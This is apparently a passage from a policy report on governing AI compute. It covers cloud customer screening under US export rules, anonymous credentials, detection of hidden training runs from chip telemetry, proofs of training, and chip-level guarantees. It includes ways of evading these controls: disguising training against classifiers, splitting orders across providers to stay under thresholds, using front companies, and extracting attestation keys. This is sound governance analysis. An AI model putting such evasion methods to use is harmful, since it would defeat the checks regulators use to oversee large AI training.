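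This inquiry covers more than the license test does. If the Lisbon start-up rented its 2,000 chips in Frankfurt and a Chinese investor held 10% of its shares, the investor wouldn't be its ultimate parent, but the data center would apparently still have to find out about the stake. Because the founder's nationality doesn't decide whether a license is necessary, the start-up could answer mostly with company documents, which raise fewer GDPR problems than passports do.

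Honest customers still have to say who owns them, because a data center operator can't identify a Chinese-owned company in Portugal without asking companies there about their ownership. Even before the November rule, Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered entities worldwide* (2026) advised exporters to analyze beneficial ownership across their customer base, wherever the customers operate.

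The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. To rely on this exemption, the data center has to know what the customer is doing with the chips. Data centers typically can't inspect a customer's code, so they would probably have to accept the customer's own description.

#### What they keep and report

Export regulations generally require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years. Those records would presumably include the documents supporting a decision that no license was needed, so the start-up's ownership file could be kept longer than the two years in the 2024 draft.

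Under the November rule, BIS would normally learn about a large cloud customer from a license application, which it reviews case by case. The rule doesn't appear to require routine reports on every such customer. A customer that wants the license has a good reason to consent to being named, which should ease concerns that an American cloud company with a data center abroad would violate the Stored Communications Act by naming it in the application.

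Elsewhere, in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires license applicants to list remote users that are located in any of eight places, including China and Russia, or have an ultimate parent there.

The November rule's monthly reports belong to a different provision, which requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the license requirement on condition that the reports are filed. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the exempt companies file them, while Morrison Foerster assigns the duty to whoever exports or transfers the chips.

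The greater risk to commercial secrecy may come from chip sellers. The license requirement depends on what the seller knows, and in export law "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. A seller can't avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking, so it has a reason to question data centers about their customers, as Nvidia reportedly does already. The start-up's plans could reach a chipmaker without any official requesting them. A data center could limit the disclosure by certifying that it serves no covered customer above the threshold, instead of handing over a customer list.

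#### Objections so far

Commerce put the rule into force without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public has until January 19, 2027, to comment. Morrison Foerster urged companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up compute, but no privacy or confidentiality objection seems to have become prominent yet. The rule affects far fewer customers than the 2024 draft would have, and those it restricts are mostly Chinese-owned companies with few defenders in Washington.

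A data center may want to describe its customers to show how hard the checks are. It can ask BIS to keep those details confidential, but it must mark them, justify the secrecy and file a second version for publication.

### Adding up one customer's use

A threshold works only if the provider knows what counts as one customer. Suppose a Chinese-owned company rents 400 H100s in its own name and another 400 through a subsidiary. Neither account exceeds 12 million TPP, but together they do.

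Within one data center, a provider could partly solve this without knowing customers' names. Chips training the same model exchange data constantly, so the provider could count all the chips working together on one fast network as a single order, whoever pays for them. This is less reliable for reinforcement learning, where separate groups of chips can generate attempts at a task and send back only the results. The provider also wouldn't learn whether the customer has a Chinese parent company.

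The November rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", which share work and data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also adds different customers together, because it refers to compute for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. If BIS means the combined total, 76 unrelated Chinese-owned customers with ten H100s each would together exceed the threshold. The data center would then need to know who owned even its small customers, which would remove much of the privacy benefit. BIS could settle this by stating that the threshold applies to each corporate group separately.

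Adding up use across providers is harder, because Microsoft doesn't know what its customers rent from Amazon. A company that divided 760 chips equally among ten providers would have only 76 at each. To be sure that at least one provider noticed a customer at the threshold, all ten would have to screen anyone renting 76 or more chips. Somebody would then have to recognize the same company, or two companies with the same parent, in ten sets of records.

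A government register could do the matching, but it would bring back the civil-liberties objection to keeping files on customers nobody suspects. If the providers shared their records instead, they would see their competitors' customer lists. Customers could declare their own totals, but those that split orders to avoid screening would be the least likely to do so honestly.

A regulator might do better to accept that some customers could stay under a reporting threshold by splitting a conventional training run among providers. Splitting one run among ten providers is slow and expensive, and preventing it would mean identifying many small customers to catch a few evaders. That judgment would change if training across distant data centers became cheap. Cryptographic matching might let providers compare totals without revealing their customer lists, but they would still have to establish that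 two accounts belonged to the same customer.

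## Technical designs that prove a fact without disclosing the record

A rule often depends on a single fact, such as whether a customer comes from an embargoed country or whether a company is training a large model. The customer may be able to prove that fact without handing over a passport or code. Comparing customers' totals without exchanging customer lists is one use of this idea. Engineers have designed such proofs for people's identities, the kind of work a group of chips is doing, and the details of a training run.

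### An identity check without a name

Suppose a rule forbade American cloud companies to serve citizens of certain countries, and the Heidelberg researcher wanted to rent chips from one of them. She could use a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The exchange would go like this:

1. A German authority checks who she is and signs a digital credential containing her name, date of birth and nationality. The credential also contains a public key, whose matching private key never leaves a secure chip in her phone.
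2. The cloud company sends her phone the list of countries and a fresh random number.
3. Her phone computes a proof that she holds a credential with a valid German signature, that her nationality isn't on the list, that the credential is still valid and that her phone has signed the random number.
4. The company checks the proof against the German authority's public key and opens the account.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old proof, and the key in the phone makes it harder to share one credential among many people.

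If the researcher loses her phone, Germany will revoke the credential, and the company needs to know. In a simple design, the credential includes a web address where the company can check whether it has been revoked. Hoepman (2024), in *Privacy Friendly Digital Identity Wallets?*, objects that these lookups let the issuer link her to the places where she uses the credential. The issuer could instead publish one status list covering all credentials. The company would download the whole list, and her phone would prove that her entry is not marked as revoked without showing which entry is hers.

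The company may also need to add up her orders. Her phone can compute a pseudonym from a secret tied to her credential and a label such as "this company, 2027":

pseudonym = F(secret, label).

The function F turns a customer's secret and a company's label into a pseudonym, and nobody can practically reverse it. The same secret and label always produce the same pseudonym, so the company can add up the customer's March and June orders. Another company's label gives her a pseudonym that nobody can connect to the first. If ten providers agreed on one label, they could add up her use across all ten without her name, but they could also track her from one provider to the next.

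| | Passport scan | Wallet with ordinary signatures | Zero-knowledge proof with a pseudonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider sees | Everything on the page | The details she chooses to show, and a recognizable signature | That she meets the condition, who issued the credential, and the pseudonym |
| What the issuing government sees | Nothing, unless it gets the provider's records | Nothing directly, but it could match the provider's records to its own | That it gave her a credential |
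| What an investigator can get from the provider | Her name and the scan | The details she showed | The pseudonym |
| Whom she must trust | The provider | The provider and the issuer not to compare records | The issuer not to withdraw the credential, and the software in her phone |
| Maturity | In general use | A few EU countries | Working software, little deployment |

Proving that a customer isn't on a sanctions list is harder. If the list gave every person a unique number, her phone could prove that her number falls between two neighboring entries and so isn't on it. But real sanctions lists contain names, aliases and sometimes approximate birth dates, so companies look for near matches and an employee decides whether each one is the customer. A bank that had already screened her could sign a dated statement that it found no match, and she could prove that she held a recent one. The bank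 would still have a file on her, but the cloud company wouldn't need its own.

For BIS's November 2026 rule, a company register or bank would have to sign a statement about the Lisbon start-up's owners. The proof would hide their names, but it would be no more accurate than the register, so a front company could pass.

A foreign government can also sign false credentials for its own hackers, so the provider has to decide which governments to trust. Customers from other countries will need some other proof. The opposition editor could be one of those customers. Even if the provider accepted her government's credentials, the government could refuse to give her one or revoke it later.

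### Europe's wallet and its critics

EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app for official documents, by December 24, 2026. Only three of the 27 had delivered one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that a Latvian official expects practically no country to meet the deadline.

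The wallet's identity credential uses ordinary digital signatures. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) explains that the issuer signs a scrambled version of each detail, mixed with a random number. The researcher reveals the random number only for the details she wants to show, so she can prove her nationality without giving her address. But the signature is the same each time, so two companies that compared records could recognize her. Issuers can prevent this by giving her many single-use copies of the credential.

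Single-use copies of a credential don't protect the holder from the issuer. *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (II)*, from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), considers an issuer that stores the unique values in every credential it signs. If a company gave the issuer one of these values, the issuer could look up whose it was. Digital-rights groups warn that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

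Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026) point out in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* that EU law forbids a design that lets issuers track users, but they say the technical rules keep zero-knowledge proofs out of the national identity credential. The credential must use officially approved cryptography, which does not include these proofs. The secure chips in phones also don't support them directly.

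Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Google's Longfellow system took 1.17 seconds to produce an age proof on a phone and 0.68 seconds to verify it, including the revocation check, according to eid-privacy's *crescent longfellow showdown* (2025). Longfellow works with signatures that issuers already use, but developers cannot easily adapt it to new statements, such as "not from a listed country". Microsoft's Crescent is easier to extend, but it needed up to 140 seconds of preparation per credential on a workstation. Flamini and colleagues estimate that a proof would take about a hundredth of a second with signatures designed for such proofs.

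The pseudonym is further from use. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, notes that wallets must be able to create a different pseudonym for each company, but the current design also lets users delete one and get another. A customer could therefore return to the same company without being recognized. The wallet's technical framework leaves a one-per-person pseudonym as a future requirement. Porcelli also found that zero-knowledge proofs were an option in the wallet's official software library but switched off in the sample app.

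Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs also reveal who signed the credential, which often gives away the holder's citizenship. Flamini and colleagues have a method that hides the signer among up to about 64 issuers. The researcher could use it to prove that an EU country had issued her credential without revealing which one, and the proof would be smaller than five kilobytes.

The EU's separate age-verification system is the closest to a working precedent. ageverification.dev's *ANNEX B* describes a proof that a user holds a valid age credential and controls the phone it is tied to, without requiring any changes from the issuer. A cloud company could use the same structure to verify a customer's nationality.

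These methods suit age checks better than customer screening. Flamini and colleagues treat identity checks at banks as cases of full disclosure, in which strong privacy matters little. BIS's 2024 draft would have been another such case, because it required providers to hold each foreign customer's name and address, and no proof can meet that requirement while withholding them. Providers could use these methods only if BIS accepted proof of a specific fact about a customer in place of the identifying record.

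An investigator who traced an attack to the account would then find only a pseudonym, which would defeat much of the purpose of the file. Cryptographers have designed credentials that include an encrypted copy of the holder's name, which a court or another trusted body can decrypt. This would preserve tracing, but everyone would have to rely on whoever held the key. If the researcher pays by card, the provider learns her name anyway, so an anonymous credential mainly spares her the passport scan.

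### Telling training from other work

A provider can rule out most customers by counting chips, as it could with the Lisbon start-up, which rented 2,000. If the start-up had instead rented 30,000 chips for 60 days, it could have performed at most about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which is above BSA's threshold of 10^26. The provider would then need to know whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions.

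Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider ask such customers what they are doing and check the answers against measurements of the hardware. Large training runs tend to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. The provider can see this without reading any code or data.

Training also differs from ordinary use on a single chip, because the computer has to adjust the weights as well as process the text.

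Three studies from 2026 tested how reliably outsiders can recognize this. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. It sampled them once a second over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a sensor clamped around one chip's power cables to record the current 10 million times a second.

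Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar sensor but a different method. He recorded the work a customer had declared, such as answering questions, and flagged anything that looked different, so the monitor needed no examples of training.

| Study | Test | Main result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip, up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% of non-training work flagged |
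| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip, 17 AI models | 97% accuracy on models the classifier hadn't seen | Included in the accuracy figure |
| Kimpson | One chip, one small model | Caught all 188 episodes of hidden training | One in 8.8 hours of declared work |

These results are better than the 95% that Heim and colleagues cited in 2024. The researchers also tested attempts to disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier averaged 95.2% on kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, but fell to 43% in the hardest case, where the person hiding the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would be expensive for anyone paying for thousands of chips.

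Nobody has shown that the methods work equally well on a real cluster of 10,000 chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes from a model that a facility-wide power meter could detect synchronized training, because power use rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Testing this in a real building would be a useful next step.

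#### False alarms

Even with a low error rate, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong. Suppose a provider classifies 1,000 jobs, of which ten are reportable training runs. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, it would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 30 of the other 990, so about three out of four flagged jobs would not be reportable.

The provider can avoid most of these mistakes by counting chips first. If only 20 jobs are large enough to reach the threshold, and 10 of them are training runs, the same error rate gives an average of 0.3 false alarms. A provider that classified every customer would therefore invade more people's privacy and get worse results.

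Continuous monitoring has a similar problem. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, giving every chip in the start-up's original order its own monitor would produce about 327,000 false alarms over 2,880,000 chip-hours. That estimate is rough, because the rate is based on a single alarm and a sensible system would combine the signals from many chips. It still shows why an alarm should lead to a question for the customer rather than an automatic report to BIS.

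#### What the measurements still reveal

Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving because they contain no code, training data or model weights. The description is fair for readings taken once a second, though they still show when the start-up trains, how long its runs last and when a run fails. Rivals could use some of that information.

More detailed measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the weights of AI models. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from records of which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active. A sensor that a regulator installs to detect training might therefore collect data that reveals trade secrets or private conversations.

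The regulator could reduce this risk by measuring less. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256. A rule could set a maximum rate and require the provider to delete the recordings once it had classified the job. Otherwise an investigator might obtain them later with a court order.

If the provider takes the measurements, the government might receive only a yes or no, but it has to trust the provider's equipment. Rahman and Tajdari say chip readings need protection against tampering when the operator may be hiding something, and only the chip maker can easily build that in. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores signals that don't depend on the manufacturer's software, but this work is at an earlier stage.

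With a government sensor, officials would not have to rely on the provider or Nvidia, but they would need access to the building and would hold a continuous record of a private company's activity. In Kimpson's method, the monitor can also fail without warning if the recording of declared work is incomplete or someone has tampered with it.

A yes or no is still information about a customer, so the Stored Communications Act's limits on volunteering records to BIS would still apply.

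### Proofs about a training run

Besides whether chips are training a model, a regulator may want to know how many operations a run used or whether the developer trained on a certain kind of data. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep evidence for later inspection. Each chip would periodically store a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, a short code from which nobody can reconstruct them. The developer would keep a record of the training run.

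Inspectors would later choose some chips and ask the developer to explain their fingerprints. They could repeat small parts of the run on computers that both sides trust and check that the weights match. They would not need to inspect every chip. If 500 of a data center's 10,000 chips had taken part in an undeclared run, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

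This is closer to a tax audit than to routine reporting. The government learns about the runs it inspects, and most of the evidence stays with the developer. But the government has to know where the chips are, so Shavit's plan also requires tracking their sale. Any register of chip owners would raise some of the same objections as a register of cloud customers.

#### Confidential computing

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a program's memory while the program runs, so that even the company that owns the machine can't read it. Nvidia's H100 and recent server processors from Intel and AMD have this feature. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software it has loaded. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

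The Lisbon start-up could run its training inside this protected area, alongside a small program that counts operations. The program would output one result, such as "fewer than 10^26 operations". The provider and the government would see that result and the attestation, but not the start-up's code, data or weights. Heim and colleagues considered this promising in 2024, though developers had not yet fully validated such techniques in practice.

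An attestation would let BIS check the start-up's figure, which would address the main weakness of BSA's proposal that customers report their own compute use. BIS would still not know whether the start-up had rented chips elsewhere.

Everyone would have to trust the chip maker, because a company that controls the signing keys could sign false statements. Foreign customers might worry that the U.S. government could order an American manufacturer to do so. Everyone would also have to trust the hardware. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from protected programs on recent Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. A data center's owner has that kind of access, so attestation is weakest when the owner is under suspicion.

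#### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer could avoid relying on the chip maker by proving mathematically how it trained the model. It would first publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the training data and starting weights without revealing them. For each training step, it would prove that the new weights follow from the old ones and the data. It could then combine these proofs into one that a regulator could check quickly without seeing the data or weights.

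Producing a proof takes far longer than checking it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each step took about 17 seconds in its smaller setting and 31 seconds in a larger one. At 17 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. A laptop could check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. These figures are for fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model, and the training changed only a small set of added weights.

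*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that proving a calculation by a model with 7 billion parameters took 249 to 341 times as long as the calculation. If the lower ratio applied to the Lisbon start-up's first training run, which cost $5.76 million, the proof would cost about $1.4 billion. The ratio for a full training run could be different, but it would have to be far lower before any developer would pay for a proof.

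*zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters. Its figures come from measuring individual operations on synthetic data and adding up the results, so they don't describe a complete training run either.

Even a proof that took little compute could show that the start-up trained one model as it claimed, but not that it trained no others. A regulator worried about hidden training runs would still need to count chips, inspect logs or measure power.

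### A rule built into the chip

The 2025 proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would put the check, and possibly its enforcement, next to the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the overview, written for ARIA, a British government research agency. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the main parts. A separate "guarantee processor" would monitor what goes in and out of the chip, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. The processor could confirm that a job followed an agreed rule, or block one that didn't.

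| Design | What the provider sees | What the government sees | Whom one must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chip logs | Fingerprints it can't read | The sampled chips and parts of the run | The chip maker and whoever tracks chip sales | Proposal |
| Confidential computing | One answer and an attestation | The same, if the customer sends it | The chip maker and the counting program | Hardware on sale, little tested for regulation |
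| Zero-knowledge proof of training | A short proof | The same | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Prototypes for small tasks |
| Guarantee processor | Whether the job may run | Depends on the rules | The manufacturer and whoever approves the rules | Proposal |

The fear of wider use is strongest for the last row. "Flexible" means that the rules could change after the chip is sold. Regulators have good reason to want this, because a compute threshold can become outdated within a few years. But officials who could update a limit on training might later add a ban on certain customers, a duty to report what a model is for, or a way to switch off chips in a country that had fallen out with the United States. A software update could widen the rules in this way without a public vote, whereas Congress had to pass a law to widen the range of companies covered by FISA Section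 702.

Such suspicions already affect chip sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. An older precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993. It encrypted phone calls but let officials with legal authority decrypt them. The government abandoned it after wide public opposition and the discovery of a technical flaw.

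Designers could limit the danger by publishing the software and requiring several governments to sign each update. They could also leave out any direct connection to a regulator, so that the chip would give its signed answer to the customer, who would decide whether to pass it on or do without the chips. The customer would then at least know what the government had received. However, she has little real choice if she can't rent chips anywhere without agreeing, and a list of permitted questions protects her only as long as governments can't easily add to it.
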